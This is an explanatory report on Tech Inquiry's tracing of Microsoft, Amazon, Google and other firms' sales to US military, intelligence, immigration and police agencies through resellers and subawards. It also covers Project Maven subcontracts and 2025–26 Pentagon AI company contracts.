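# Tech Inquiry's reporting on Big Tech contracts with the US military, immigration agencies and police

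## Tech Inquiry and the records of US government purchasing

Tech Inquiry is a small American nonprofit that traces what technology companies sell to the US military, intelligence services, immigration agencies and police. It uses public purchasing records and government documents that it requests under freedom-of-information law. It is best known for finding that Microsoft, Amazon and Google supply these agencies far more often than their direct contracts suggest, because many of the sales go through resellers, which hold the government contract and supply another company's software, cloud service or hardware under it. Jack Poulson, the group's executive director, published the finding in July 2020 in *Reports of a Silicon Valley/Military Divide Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*. He reported, for example, that Amazon's cloud sales to the Justice, Homeland Security and Defense departments went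 almost entirely through intermediaries.

### Founders, money and present work

Poulson was an AI researcher at Google until 2018, when he came across source code for Project Dragonfly, a version of the search engine for mainland China that blacklisted queries including "human rights". He resigned publicly in protest, which made him a spokesman for technology workers who objected to what their employers were building.

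Technology executives and defence officials then began inviting him to confidential meetings to speak for the objectors, according to a journalist's profile of him on the website of the Action Center on Race and the Economy (ACRE), a campaign group. Poulson doubts that he changed any minds, but he learned who attended and who had dealings with whom. Exposing those relationships became the purpose of Tech Inquiry.

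He founded it in the summer of 2019 with four others. Irene Knapp and Laura Nolan had also been dissidents at Google. Liz O'Sullivan, an anti-surveillance advocate, had worked at Clarifai, an AI company with military contracts. Shauna Gordon-McKeon was a technology consultant. They deliberately did not build a website for roughly the first year because they thought technology workers were too quick to assume that change comes through software.

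The group takes no money from corporations or from foundations tied to technology billionaires, such as the Gates Foundation or the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative. When the profile on ACRE's website came out in the early 2020s, the most common contribution was $50 a month from an individual. Everyone had so far worked unpaid, but a commission from the union federation UNI Global was about to bring in some income, and there was enough money for one part-time post. Tech Inquiry's members favour restrictions on military technology, though the group wants people of any opinion to be able to use its data. The purchasing records are public, so readers can check most of what it reports.

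The work has since expanded beyond the United States. *Surveilling the Surveillance Industry*, the Disruption Institute's page on Poulson's research fellowship there, describes purchasing records from more than 30 US-allied countries. It also describes an attempt to map the purchases of every American military base, embassy and federal prison, and of every office of the two main immigration enforcement agencies, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection (CBP).

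In October 2024 a technology executive sued Tech Inquiry, Poulson and two companies over the posting of a sealed arrest report. The suit does not concern the group's contract findings. A San Francisco judge struck out the claims. Seager (2025), in *Defendant/Respondent Tech Inquiry, Inc.'s Response Brief*, asked the appeal court to uphold that ruling and noted that the group's website was still up in December 2025. The appeal was continuing in June 2026, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog.

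### The quarrel over a "divide"

The 2020 report grew out of a dispute over Google's work on Project Maven, a programme the Pentagon started in 2017 to apply AI to drone and satellite imagery. Google was building software for it that tracked objects in drone footage, and in 2018 thousands of the company's employees objected. That June Google promised not to renew the contract when it ran out and published a set of AI Principles, which included a commitment not to build AI for weapons. Maven continued without Google. According to the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, Maven's descendant, a Palantir product called the Maven Smart System, became a Pentagon program of record in March 2026, which opened it to every branch of the military.

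A few months after the Maven decision, Google also dropped out of the competition for a very large Pentagon cloud contract, the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI). It cited possible conflicts with the new principles and its lack of some government certifications. Poulson's guess, a reasonable one, is that Google mostly wanted to avoid the embarrassment of losing, since Amazon or Microsoft was almost certain to win.

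According to Poulson, critics of Google's choice included corporate executives and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer. Between them, they called the choice "treasonous" and described the divide between Silicon Valley and the military as a "national-security threat". Larry Ellison, the co-founder of Oracle, which was a bidder for JEDI, said he could not see how Google could pursue business in China while staying away from the US military.

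Poulson took the complaint to contain two claims, one about whether Silicon Valley had really withdrawn its skills from the military and one about human rights, since the critics kept bringing up Google's dealings with China. He answered the second by arguing that the Pentagon scolded companies for helping authoritarian governments only when those companies would not also work for the Pentagon. Microsoft, for example, had censored its Bing search engine for China and remained a welcome supplier. Purchasing records can't settle much about this argument, since at best they show which of the companies were suppliers.

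Facebook, Apple and Twitter were the only well-known technology companies Poulson examined that appeared to be staying out of major military and law enforcement contracts. Google had never stopped working with the military. When it announced its AI principles, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said it would continue that work in areas such as cybersecurity, training and recruitment. In May 2020, Google's cloud division won a contract from the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys from commercial technology firms. The unit's director, Michael Brown, had said in July 2019 that coverage of the Maven affair was "overblown".

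So the general claim of a divide looks wrong, but the purchasing data does not refute a narrower complaint, that one of the strongest AI research companies in the world had refused one particular kind of military AI work. Other firms' sales of office software or cloud storage are irrelevant to that complaint. Poulson answers it with a moral argument, which contract data cannot settle. He argues that a civilian institution has no duty to militarise just because it employs prominent researchers.

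### Three kinds of record

Poulson began by sending many Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) requests through the Office of the Secretary of Defense, asking for contracts that involved Silicon Valley companies. Many went unanswered, and the replies that came were slow and heavily redacted. The early correspondence also taught him that he could hardly write a proper request without understanding the government's purchasing data, where each contract has its own identifying number. Since he had to learn the data anyway, he reasoned that studying it thoroughly might be more useful than the documents he was waiting for.

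The documents include the contracts themselves, which the data lacks. Through one request, Poulson obtained an Air Force contract to test software from Transvoyant, a Virginia company. The title describes a pilot in "predictive logistics", but the deliverables include continuous awareness of the battlespace, covering intelligence, political climates and the actions of adversaries. Another request, for contracts with the Dell subsidiary Pivotal Software, took nearly a year.

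The bulk data comes mainly from the Federal Procurement Data System (FPDS), the government's database of prime contracts, which are made directly between an agency and a company. Each record is a summary that lists the company's name and address, the agency that signed and the agency that asked for the purchase, the dates, several measures of value, the number of offers received, and a line or two on what the agency is buying. Tens of thousands of new or amended records appear on a typical day. The public data leaves out classified contracts. According to *Contract Awards in SAM.gov*, a guide from the General Services Administration, which is responsible for the system, it covers unclassified contract actions above the "micro-purchase threshold", the level below which officials can buy small items with little formality.

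Published records can be late or wrong. Defense Department records reach the public after a 90-day delay, and officials sometimes correct an entry years after the contract was signed. Poulson cites a 2017 finding by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that fewer than one per cent of awards were fully consistent. Some buyers are also hard to identify. The National Security Agency appeared only in the field for the requesting office, and the Defense Intelligence Agency was often listed only as the Department of Defense.

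USAspending, the government's public spending website, carries much of the same information and adds a third kind of record, the subaward. When a prime contractor pays another company to do part of the work, it publicly reports that subcontract as a subaward, giving the second company's name and the sum. A Maven subcontractor such as Google could therefore appear on USAspending while FPDS listed only the prime contractor. Payments that the prime contractor does not report are missing from the site.

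Tech Inquiry needed its own copy of the data to search it freely. According to USAspending's database guide, a full, indexed copy needed more than 1.5 terabytes of space, which would have cost about $500 a month to rent. The group could not afford that, so Poulson kept the complete FPDS data on a private workstation and put a selection online. The public site opened alongside the 2020 report and had summaries for over 100,000 companies.

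GSA's *FPDS.gov Decommissions on February 24, 2026* (2026) announced that the public FPDS search page would close on that date and that searches would move to SAM.gov, a larger federal contracting site. GSA moved nearly all the data, with exceptions including NASA's own awards, but users must open an account to search SAM.gov. USAspending still doesn't require one. In January 2025, Poulson reported in his newsletter, *All-Source Intelligence*, that the government had already disabled anonymous access for billions of dollars of military AI contracts.

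The daily bulk feed, from which Tech Inquiry built its copy, is also being retired. *Contract Awards Data and Searching Now in SAM.gov* (2026), a notice dated 11 August, scheduled its retirement for later in the 2026 fiscal year, which ended on 30 September. According to GSA's comparison of the two services, the replacement does not support searching by contract description, which is often the only place where a reseller's record mentions Microsoft or Amazon. People who download the records in bulk can still search that text, provided the descriptions are included, but people who search directly on the government's server cannot.

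### The JEDI record

The record for the JEDI contract shows how carefully the money figures need to be read. The Pentagon awarded JEDI to Microsoft on 25 October 2019, and the FPDS entry has the number HQ0034-20-D-0001. Washington Headquarters Services, which handles contracts for the Pentagon's central offices, signed the contract at the request of the Defense Department's chief information officer. The entry describes the purchase as commercial cloud infrastructure for the department's "business and mission operations". The Pentagon received seven offers under full and open competition.

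The records give two amounts for JEDI. The obligated amount, which is the money the government has legally committed so far, is $0. The "base and all options value", also called the potential value, is $10 billion. This is the contract ceiling, the most the contract could be worth if the government used every option to extend it or buy more. Newspapers generally reported the ceiling, so JEDI became known as "a $10 billion contract".

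Dana Deasy, then the Pentagon's chief information officer, tried to correct the impression. The department could end the contract after two, five or eight years. Microsoft's guaranteed minimum was $1 million over the first two years, one ten-thousandth of the headline figure.

The zero is just as misleading, because a reader who opened only the main record would conclude that Microsoft was due nothing. JEDI was a framework under which the Pentagon would place orders, and each order has its own record that refers back to the main one. Poulson found one such order for exactly $1 million, which is probably the guaranteed minimum. To learn how much the government had committed, one has to add up the obligated amounts of all the orders.

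FPDS has a third measure between these two, the current value, which counts the basic contract plus the options that the government has already used. When the data is sound, the running totals should satisfy

obligated amount ≤ current value ≤ contract ceiling.

Poulson found several contracts, typically Defense Department purchases made through GSA, with obligated and current values of zero but a ceiling of almost exactly one trillion dollars. He concluded that it is a serious mistake to treat any one of the three figures as a contract's value, and he compared companies by their rank among an agency's suppliers instead of by dollars.

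Ranking companies only partly solves this problem. Poulson ranked each company by all three measures and kept its best result, so a high contract ceiling alone could raise a company's rank. Microsoft came second among suppliers to the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the Pentagon's computing, and Poulson acknowledged that this was entirely due to the JEDI contract. The Pentagon cancelled that contract in July 2021, with Amazon's legal challenge to the award still unresolved, and never placed orders for most of the $10 billion.

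## How resellers hide a supplier and how Tech Inquiry traces it

The JEDI record at least had Microsoft's name on it, because the Pentagon had bought from Microsoft directly. Many sales of technology to the government have no entry naming the supplier. This can happen in two ways, which leave different traces in the data.

An agency may buy a company's services through a reseller. Poulson reported in *Easy as PAI (Publicly Available Information)* (2021) that CBP had bought more than $57 million of Amazon's cloud computing from Four Points Technology, a small company in Virginia, by September 2021. FPDS therefore lists Four Points as the supplier and mentions Amazon, if at all, only in the description.

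The supplier may instead be a subcontractor, as Google was on Project Maven under the contractor ECS Federal. Unless the FPDS description names the supplier, the only trace is a subaward.

The word "subcontract" has blurred this difference. Poulson's 2020 report counted "subcontracts" for each technology company. *Contracts between Big Tech and the military can fly under the radar*, a radio interview with him (Stewart, 2020), credited Microsoft with more than 5,000 subcontracts, and The Independent's *New report alleges deep co-operation between Microsoft, Google, Amazon and US military* used the same word. But Poulson had found these contracts in FPDS, which contains no subawards, and in 2021 he wrote that the earlier report had "focused entirely on prime awards". Both descriptions fit because he had counted prime contracts held by resellers and other intermediaries, under which another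 company's products reached the government.

His loose usage has some basis in law. According to the National Law Review, procurement rules and court decisions define a subcontractor broadly, by function, but the duty to report subcontracts is narrower. *Subpart 4.14* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for federal purchasing, applies to contracts worth $40,000 or more and covers only the first tier, the companies that the prime contractor pays directly. It does not require disclosure of classified information. According to the contracting site SamSearch, the reporting clause also excludes ordinary supplier arrangements that serve several contracts at once. A reseller with a standing agreement to sell Amazon's services to many agencies may therefore have no subaward to report, which would leave the FPDS description as the only trace of Amazon in the bulk data.

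### Why agencies buy through resellers

Poulson told Stewart that technology companies' subcontracts go unnoticed and that this is "purposefully obscured". Much of the reseller trade has a duller explanation.

Federal law sets agencies a goal of awarding 23 per cent of their contracts to small businesses. Four Points is a veteran-owned small business, so an agency that buys Amazon's cloud through it can count the purchase towards the goal. Tau reported in *Billions In Taxpayer Dollars Set Aside For Small Businesses*, an investigation for the news outlet NOTUS, that the government has routed about $5 billion through the company since 2008, largely for technology giants' products. Regulations require resellers to add value, and their executives point to services such as handling billing and simplifying contracts. But the Labor Department's agreement with Four Points, worth up to $35 million,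 included the line "Only resale service required."

Federal purchasing is also slow and hard to learn. In Breaking Defense's *Silicon Valley Giants — Not Start-Ups — Dominate DoD Tech $$* (2020), Peter Dixon, whose company guides commercial technology through the process, said the Pentagon takes years to contract for and integrate a technology. An experienced contractor can spare a software firm most of that work. Working as a subcontractor can also make a company's military sales look more distant from its ordinary trade than they are, according to the article.

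That distance can arise even when nobody is trying to hide anything. VMware, whose software underlies many cloud services, advertised that every federal agency was its customer, yet Tau found only one public contract that VMware signed directly in 2023, for $228,760 with the Air Force. Amazon's cloud division sponsored a panel interview that included one of its managers and the chief operating officer of Four Points. Neither company acted as if the relationship were secret. Purchasing data can show that a supplier is hard to see, but it is poor evidence of motive.

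Agencies may be starting to use resellers less. Bloomberg Government's *Billion-Dollar IT Work Flows From Resellers Back to Tech Firms* (2026) described a shift towards buying from the original manufacturers. Its main example was the Army's expansion of a contract with Computable Insights, a Salesforce subsidiary, from $99.7 million to $5.6 billion. Because the subsidiary has a different name, a search of company names for "Salesforce" could miss even this direct contract.

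### The 2020 procedure

Poulson used a five-step method to trace sales made through intermediaries, covering contracts signed or amended between the start of 2016 and June 2020.

He began by searching the purchase descriptions for each company's name and main products. For Microsoft he used "microsoft", "azure" (its cloud service), "windows licenses" and "windows server". For Amazon he used "amazon", "aws" and "govcloud", and for the data-analysis company Palantir he added "gotham", one of its products.

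He then read the results and removed the false matches by hand, because some of the search terms are ambiguous. For example, he searched for "tesla" to find a line of Nvidia chips, but the word could also refer to a car or to the magnet in a hospital scanner.

For each contract that survived, he gathered the whole series of related records and estimated what percentage of the money reached the technology company. This is the pass-through estimate. He multiplied the contract's value by that percentage and added the result to the company's direct contracts:

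adjusted total = direct contracts + sum of (intermediary's contract value × estimated share)

He did this for the obligated amount, the current value and the contract ceiling. He reviewed the largest contracts first, since mistakes there would matter most. Last, he ranked the agency's suppliers again using the new totals.

An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose a software company has $2 million of direct contracts with an agency, and the search finds three more contracts in resellers' hands. One is worth $10 million and is for the company's cloud service, with an estimated share of 90 per cent. Another is worth $4 million and mixes equipment with software, with an estimated share of 25 per cent. The last is worth $3 million and only requires equipment that works with the company's software, so its share is zero. In millions of dollars, the adjusted total is

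2 + (10 × 0.90) + (4 × 0.25) + (3 × 0) = 12.

A rival with $8 million of direct contracts used to rank above the company and now ranks below it. But if only 40 per cent of the cloud contract reached the company, the company's total would be $7 million and the rival would still rank higher.

The result depends heavily on the estimated shares, which outsiders can rarely check. Poulson called his estimates conservative and published his annotated lists, but in describing his procedure he gave no rule for choosing a percentage. For pure resale, a high share for the supplier is reasonable, since Tau found documents in which resellers gave 5 per cent as the industry's standard markup. The share is harder to estimate when a contract appears to include other services. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, agreed to pay a reseller called V3Gate up to $81 million for VMware software support,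 licences and "professional services". Tau obtained the contract through a FOIA request and found that, for the services, V3Gate was selling points that the department could exchange for training and support from VMware's own staff. Even the full contract may not be enough to determine the share, because court rulings have let contractors treat their unit prices as trade secrets.

The procedure also adds money to the technology company's total without subtracting it from the reseller's. Poulson ranked both Microsoft and Dell, one of Microsoft's main intermediaries, so the same dollar could count for both. That is tolerable in a ranking, but adding the companies' totals together would be a mistake.

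### What the counts measure

Poulson applied the procedure to eleven organisations. The counts below cover the contracts he kept for seven of them at the agencies he studied.

| Company | Contracts kept | Main intermediaries |
|---|---:|---|
| Microsoft | 6,860 | Dell, CDW, Insight Enterprises, Minburn Technology Group |
| Amazon | 477 | Four Points Technology, JHC Technology, ECS Federal |
| Google | 384 | Daston, DLT Solutions, Eyak Technology, Dnutch Associates |
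| Facebook | 172 | Chaise Management Group, Sage Communications, ZilYen |
| Nvidia | 163 | General Dynamics Mission Systems, Iron Bow Technologies, FCN, DH Technologies |
| Palantir | 26 | i3 Federal, Pat V. Mack, Sava Workforce Solutions, Affigent |
| Anduril | 0 | None |

Microsoft's lead comes mostly from ordinary software. Only 443 of its 6,860 contracts were for cloud services, slightly fewer than Amazon's total of 477 contracts. Most of the other 6,417 were presumably licences for Windows and similar products. These are still sales to military and law enforcement agencies, but a licence renewal for office computers counts as much in this table as a multimillion-dollar cloud contract.

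The other counts in the table also need careful reading. Facebook has more than six times as many contracts as Palantir, although Poulson considered Facebook one of the few companies staying out of major military work. Many of the Facebook purchases were advertising, especially for the agency that runs the government's foreign broadcasting. Palantir and Anduril, a maker of surveillance towers and drones, have low counts because they mostly sold to the government under their own names. A small percentage of the counted contracts merely mention the company. Poulson gave these a share of zero and left them in the lists to show that a keyword search alone is not enough.

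Reading the results by hand removes false matches, but it can't find contracts whose descriptions omit the supplier. A search for Amazon will miss a reseller's record that lists only "cloud hosting". Poulson told NBC, in remarks quoted by The Independent, that the descriptions often look "very vanilla and mundane" and that only FOIA requests reveal the details. Google's sale of AI services to CBP through a reseller called Thundercat became public that way. Tech Inquiry's contract counts are therefore probably too low for most companies, whatever the errors in the estimated shares.

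### Ranks and company names

IBM was CBP's second-largest supplier by obligated amount, third by current value and nineteenth by contract ceiling. The influence ranking uses the best of the three, so IBM ranked second. That ranking is more reliable than the one Microsoft got from JEDI, because it is based on money the government had already committed.

Poulson did not apply the keyword procedure to IBM, Dell, Cisco, Oracle and several others. He argued that further searching could only raise a company's standing, and that the leaders would become more dominant. That is right about each company's own total, but comparisons favor the companies he searched over those he didn't.

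In Acquisition Talk's *Is there really a Silicon Valley/Military divide?*, a blogger on defence purchasing objected that Poulson should have reported how much money each company received and how that compared with its revenue. The blogger estimated that Microsoft's federal contracts in 2019 came to less than half of one per cent of its revenue. After a quick search for "Amazon" and "AWS", the blogger put Amazon's federal business at only $16 million in fiscal year 2020. That figure probably illustrates Poulson's problem, since such a search could easily miss sales through resellers. The objection about scale is still a good one, because a rank doesn't show whether the contracts matter to the company.

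Even the direct totals require a lot of cleaning. Microsoft appeared in the data as "microsoftcorporation" and "microsoft corporation sitz in redmond corporation", among other spellings. The defence contractor Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) was much harder to identify. In 2013 it spun off part of its business, gave the SAIC name to the new company and renamed the parent Leidos, so an entry for "SAIC" can belong to either company. To tell them apart, Poulson needed a list of more than 60 nine-digit business numbers issued by the data company Dun & Bradstreet.

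He wrote more than 9,000 other rules for company names and more than 650 for agencies. He also recorded over 5,000 links between parent companies and subsidiaries, so a company's total could include the firms it owns. Most of the method's advantage over an ordinary search comes from this tedious work.

### Finding similar contractors

To use a keyword search, a researcher must know which company to look for. Poulson, who had built recommendation systems for a large technology company, used the same purchasing records to build a tool that could answer questions such as "Which companies contract like Palantir?"

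The software starts with a huge table of scores for how often description words, companies and agencies occur together. It approximates this table as the product of two much narrower ones, minimizing the weighted sum of squared errors plus a small penalty that keeps the numbers from growing large. The error for a pair that occurs together counts 100 times as much as it would if the pair never did. Each company gets a vector of 150 numbers, and the software treats two companies as similar when their vectors point in nearly the same direction.

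Among more than 130,000 companies, the tool matched Cellebrite, which sells products for extracting data from phones, most closely with its parent company. The next four matches were Grayshift, Pen-Link, Avail Forensics and Berla, all forensics companies. This is a good result, but one well-chosen example can't show how often the tool works. Microsoft's five closest matches included neither Amazon nor Google, because the tool compares how companies contract. Poulson used the matches only as leads.

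### What subaward data added in 2021

For the 2021 report, Tech Inquiry combined the FPDS records with subawards from USAspending. In one case, US Special Operations Command obligated about $1.6 million on a surveillance contract with a subsidiary of the British arms company BAE Systems. The subsidiary reported paying $235,000 of that to smileML, which sells software for recognising emotions in faces. No prime contract description mentioned smileML's part in this work, so the 2020 method could not have found it.

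The subaward data gives a reported payment instead of a pass-through estimate, and each subaward has its own description, which can be more informative than the main contract's. For example, the contractor Alion Science and Technology advertised one $769 million award as helping the military turn information from "innovative platforms" into intelligence. The description of Creative Radicals' $6.6 million subaward under it ran to several paragraphs and included finding "adversary targets of interest" with satellites, commercial sensor data and other publicly available information.

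However, two subcontractors on a large prime contract may not be working together or even know about each other. The Fund for the City of New York, a charity, received $150,000 under the Alion award, and Venntel, a broker of phone location data, received a smaller sum. When Poulson asked, the fund replied that it was only an intermediary for the American Geographical Society, which was mapping the oceans on video.

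The fund's reply also shows that a second intermediary can hide a supplier again. The Pentagon confirmed that Google had been a subcontractor on Maven, but the subawards that ECS Federal reported list Carahsoft, a reseller that carries Google's products, and not Google. Poulson suggested that Google's work was either undisclosed or perhaps done under Carahsoft. If Google worked under Carahsoft, the first-tier rule would explain why it is missing.

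### Gaps that searching cannot fill

Both kinds of record depend on what officials and contractors enter. GAO, Congress's auditor, reported in *Federal Spending Transparency* (2025) that only 36 of 70 agencies had confirmed completing the annual quality report on their FPDS data for fiscal year 2023, though the other 34 accounted for about a quarter of one per cent of contract spending. A more serious finding was that three of the five agencies GAO examined closely, a group that included the Defense Department, had not adequately developed or documented corrections for problems in their data.

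Subaward reports are checked less. A GAO review of grants found few tests for errors in the system that prime recipients used to report subawards, which contractors also used. GAO noted that since March 2025, USAspending has linked to information about the data's limitations beside its subaward results.

Searching for some buyers is also becoming harder. GSA's replacement for the FPDS bulk feed doesn't support searches by the names of the contracting and funding offices. Poulson used those searches to identify purchases by the National Security Agency (NSA).

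The largest gap in the public purchasing records is in intelligence contracts. Amazon's cloud contract with the NSA, worth up to $10 billion, became public only because Microsoft formally protested the award. In late 2020 the CIA chose Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and IBM for a cloud programme worth up to several billion dollars. Newspapers reported it widely, but the government withheld it from the purchasing records, as it had the CIA's earlier $600 million cloud contract with Amazon. A ranking of intelligence suppliers based on public data can therefore omit the largest contracts.

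## What the records showed about the military, immigration agencies and police

The 2020 rankings left out the largest intelligence contracts. In them, Palantir and Anduril, which openly courted military work, were modest suppliers by Poulson's measure. Microsoft, Dell, IBM and the companies descended from Hewlett-Packard generally ranked well above them.

### Established suppliers and newcomers

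Hewlett-Packard had by then split into several companies. Poulson treated three of them as a group and used the best rank among them, which almost always belonged to Perspecta, a government IT contractor. Counting only direct contracts, the group was among the top ten suppliers at 8 of the 26 agencies he compared. The consulting firms Accenture and Deloitte also outranked nearly every technology company except IBM and the Hewlett-Packard group. Breaking Defense attributed the giants' lead partly to their size, which helps a company handle the government contracting process.

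Palantir ranked highest at US Special Operations Command, which had publicly praised its software. Anduril did best at CBP, Washington Headquarters Services and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Its DARPA rank was due in large part to one battle-management contract with a ceiling of $100 million, which the Air Force signed at DARPA's request. Because DARPA's budget is much smaller than the Air Force's, the contract raised Anduril's rank more at DARPA than it would have at the Air Force.

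The order varied by agency. At the FBI, Palantir was in the top 50 by direct contracts and Dell only in the top 100. The rankings stop in mid-2020, so they don't show where Palantir ranks now that its Maven software is a program of record.

Counting sales through intermediaries changed Amazon's position the most. Direct contracts alone made Microsoft look like the only significant military supplier among the five largest technology companies, because almost all of Amazon's cloud sales were in other companies' names. One contract with the military's Transportation Command, worth up to $25 million, went through ECS Federal. Counting intermediary sales barely changed Palantir's position and did not change Anduril's.

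Nvidia's sales were also easy to miss. Many of the Nvidia contracts Poulson found were for DGX machines, compact supercomputers suited to AI. The buyers included the Army, Navy and Air Force and, to his surprise, the Department of Veterans Affairs. The machines are general-purpose computers, so it is hard to tell from the purchases what the agencies planned to use them for.

### Project Maven after Google

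In *Easy as PAI*, Poulson (2021) used the more informative subaward descriptions to find out who worked on Project Maven after Google's employees objected. He identified three prime contracts held by ECS Federal, code-named Kubera, Pavement and Avalanche. Kubera began in September 2018, and the other two in early 2020.

Poulson first had to show that the contracts belonged to Maven. Under Kubera, one subaward paid the start-up Rebellion Defense to improve the processing of captured enemy material and display the results in a Maven system. Another paid the company GATR to put "Maven appliances" into SC2S, Amazon's cloud region for secret data. Poulson identified SC2S by searching the purchasing data for the abbreviation, which he found spelled out in a subaward for F-22 fighter software.

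A subaward under Pavement mentioned Project Maven by name. The evidence linking Avalanche to Maven was weaker, consisting of a payment of about $140,000 to Prescient Edge for work that included trying to connect Maven to software for Coast Guard search and rescue.

The Pentagon's inspector general later confirmed much of this. In *Data Fusion, “Publicly Available Information”, and Project Maven*, Poulson (2022) compared his results with the inspector general's list of Maven awards from September 2018 to February 2020. The list included three ECS Federal awards: Kubera, Pavement and Bronze. Poulson had correctly identified Kubera and Pavement from descriptions alone but had missed Bronze. The third contract he had identified, Avalanche, started too late to be on the list.

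Thirty-three companies received subawards for AI and analytics under the three contracts. The table lists the five largest recipients and three others, with the sums and descriptions Poulson collected.

| Company | Reported subawards | Dates | Work described |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Microsoft | $31.6 million | July 2019 to October 2020 | Models for analysing drone video and wide-area imagery |
| Clarifai | $25.2 million | August 2019 to March 2021 | Facial recognition, video and satellite image analysis |
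| Palantir | $24.2 million | December 2018 | Software licences |
| Amazon | $19.2 million | February to October 2020 | Detecting objects in video, Covid-19 forecasting |
| General Atomics | $12.4 million | May 2020 | AI for combined sensor data |
| IBM | $5.6 million | December 2019 to April 2020 | Statistical reasoning and data display |
| Scale AI | $5.6 million | March 2020 | Systems for labelling objects in video |
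| Rebellion Defense | $1.3 million | January to March 2021 | Labelling radar images, processing captured material |

The sums for all 33 total about $198 million, and the first four companies account for roughly half. Microsoft, which attracted far less attention over Maven than Google had, received the most. The payments to Microsoft were spread over more than one year, although the profile on ACRE's website listed them under a single year.

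Clarifai's place on the list surprised Poulson more. It was a small company, and its facial recognition work went beyond the drone-video analysis Maven was known for. Other subcontractors analysed publicly available information, including social media. A company called Popily received more than $600,000 to collect and analyse social media data under a separate Booz Allen Hamilton contract that mentioned Maven.

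Not all of the money was for finding people or objects for the military. Amazon's total includes a forecasting platform for the humanitarian response to Covid-19, and a company called CrowdAI worked partly on detecting wildfires. The $198 million therefore can't all be counted as spending on drone surveillance, still less on drone strikes. The descriptions do show that Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai were developing models to analyse military video, the kind of work Google's employees had objected to.

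### The deleted records

About three years after the 2021 report, some of the evidence disappeared from the government's websites. In *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records*, Poulson identified two contracts whose records had been deleted, both with ECS Federal. One was Pavement, worth $142 million, and the other was a $52.25 million contract for gathering open-source and commercially available data on an Army network.

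A Pentagon official replied ten days after Poulson asked for comment and cited two provisions of the Federal Acquisition Regulation. One lists eleven kinds of contract action that agencies can keep out of FPDS, including those whose publication would compromise national security or reveal classified information. The other exempts agencies that are not subject to the regulation, such as the CIA. Poulson asked which exempt agency was involved and whether the national security grounds applied, but the Pentagon refused to say.

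The department gave a legal basis but no reason. It may have had a good reason, since subaward descriptions can reveal a lot when read together, as Poulson had just shown. But the records had been public for years, and Tech Inquiry left its copies online.

The deletion makes the Maven findings harder to check. At least $12.4 million of Microsoft's $31.6 million came through Pavement, so anyone reproducing that figure must now rely on Tech Inquiry's copy. In a brochure about Maven, which is now under the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the contractor, ECS (2026), takes credit for bringing commercial and academic partners into the programme.

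### The $28 billion estimate

The largest sum attributed to Tech Inquiry is an estimate that Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet, were "awarded" about $28 billion from 2018 to 2022. *How Big Tech and Silicon Valley are Transforming the Military-Industrial Complex* (González, 2024), a paper for Brown University's Costs of War project, credited the group with the estimate. Microsoft's share was $13.5 billion, Amazon's $10.2 billion and Alphabet's $4.3 billion. The total is one of the hardest to interpret because the paper's summary does not specify whether these figures are contract ceilings or money the government had committed.

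The figures can't include the full ceilings of all the contracts. Microsoft's 2021 contract to supply the Army with augmented-reality goggles had a ceiling of about $22 billion, well above the estimate for everything Microsoft was awarded. That contract was missing from USAspending because it used a special type of agreement that appears only in FPDS. González also calculated that the five largest technology contracts of 2019 to 2022 had combined ceilings of at least $53 billion, almost twice the estimated total for the three companies.

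The estimate also doesn't appear to measure money spent. The Amazon sales that Tech Inquiry documented at individual agencies were mostly in the tens of millions of dollars, far below $10.2 billion. Counting the full ceiling of Amazon's NSA contract, up to $10 billion, could account for nearly all of that figure. The match may be a coincidence, but it is a good reason not to quote the $28 billion as revenue.

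Shared contracts also make the total harder to estimate. After the Pentagon cancelled JEDI, it divided the replacement contract among Google, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon (Copp and O'Brien 2022). The four companies share a $9 billion ceiling. Counting it in full for each of Microsoft, Amazon and Google would add $27 billion to their combined total, three times the most the Pentagon could spend under the contract. The estimate is best read as a sign that the awards run to billions of dollars.

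### What the AI companies agreed to do

The purchasing data leaves out contract terms. The Intercept, a news outlet, obtained some of the terms for four AI companies by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. Its *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, published in September 2026, drew on more than 400 pages from the lawsuit.

The Pentagon signed the original contracts in July 2025 with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Each was worth up to $200 million and covered prototypes of AI tools for purposes including warfighting, intelligence and logistics. Besides delivering software, the companies agreed to brief officials on their models, help shape the department's AI strategy, take part in simulated exercises and forecast the risks of future systems. In return, they could receive military test data and briefings on operational missions and threats.

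Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to the risk forecasts because they let companies judge the dangers of their own products. That is a conflict of interest, but the companies know things about their unreleased models that an outside assessor would struggle to find out. The contracts could have required assessments from both the companies and outsiders.

A 27 February 2026 amendment to OpenAI's contract provided for company engineers to work inside the military, including in "warfighting support settings". The government completely redacted the section on "System Oversight". The documents released for Google and xAI have no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for their agreements covering classified networks, which could contain one.

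Two other documents included a provision for OpenAI to minimise how often its model refused military requests. The Pentagon and OpenAI replied that these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract had no such provision. OpenAI also said its signed agreement bars the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons and for high-stakes automated decisions. Redactions make it hard for outsiders to judge how strong those limits are.

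Anthropic had refused to allow its models on classified networks without contractual bans on domestic spying and autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk in March 2026. A federal judge overturned that designation in August, but on 25 September an appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

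These documents describe what the companies agreed to do, but they don't show how the military used the tools. The Intercept cited a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Anthropic's models in bombing Iran, including to identify targets. Even a supplier may not know how its tools were used. When Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company's tools had played a part in one strike that killed 120 schoolchildren, he said he did not know.

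### Immigration agencies

Much of what Tech Inquiry found immigration agencies buying was general computing. Besides Amazon's sales to CBP, Poulson found that US Citizenship and Immigration Services had bought more than $44 million of Amazon's cloud services through the reseller JHC Technology. That agency handles applications for visas and citizenship and does not patrol the border, so its purchases are poor evidence about arrests or deportations.

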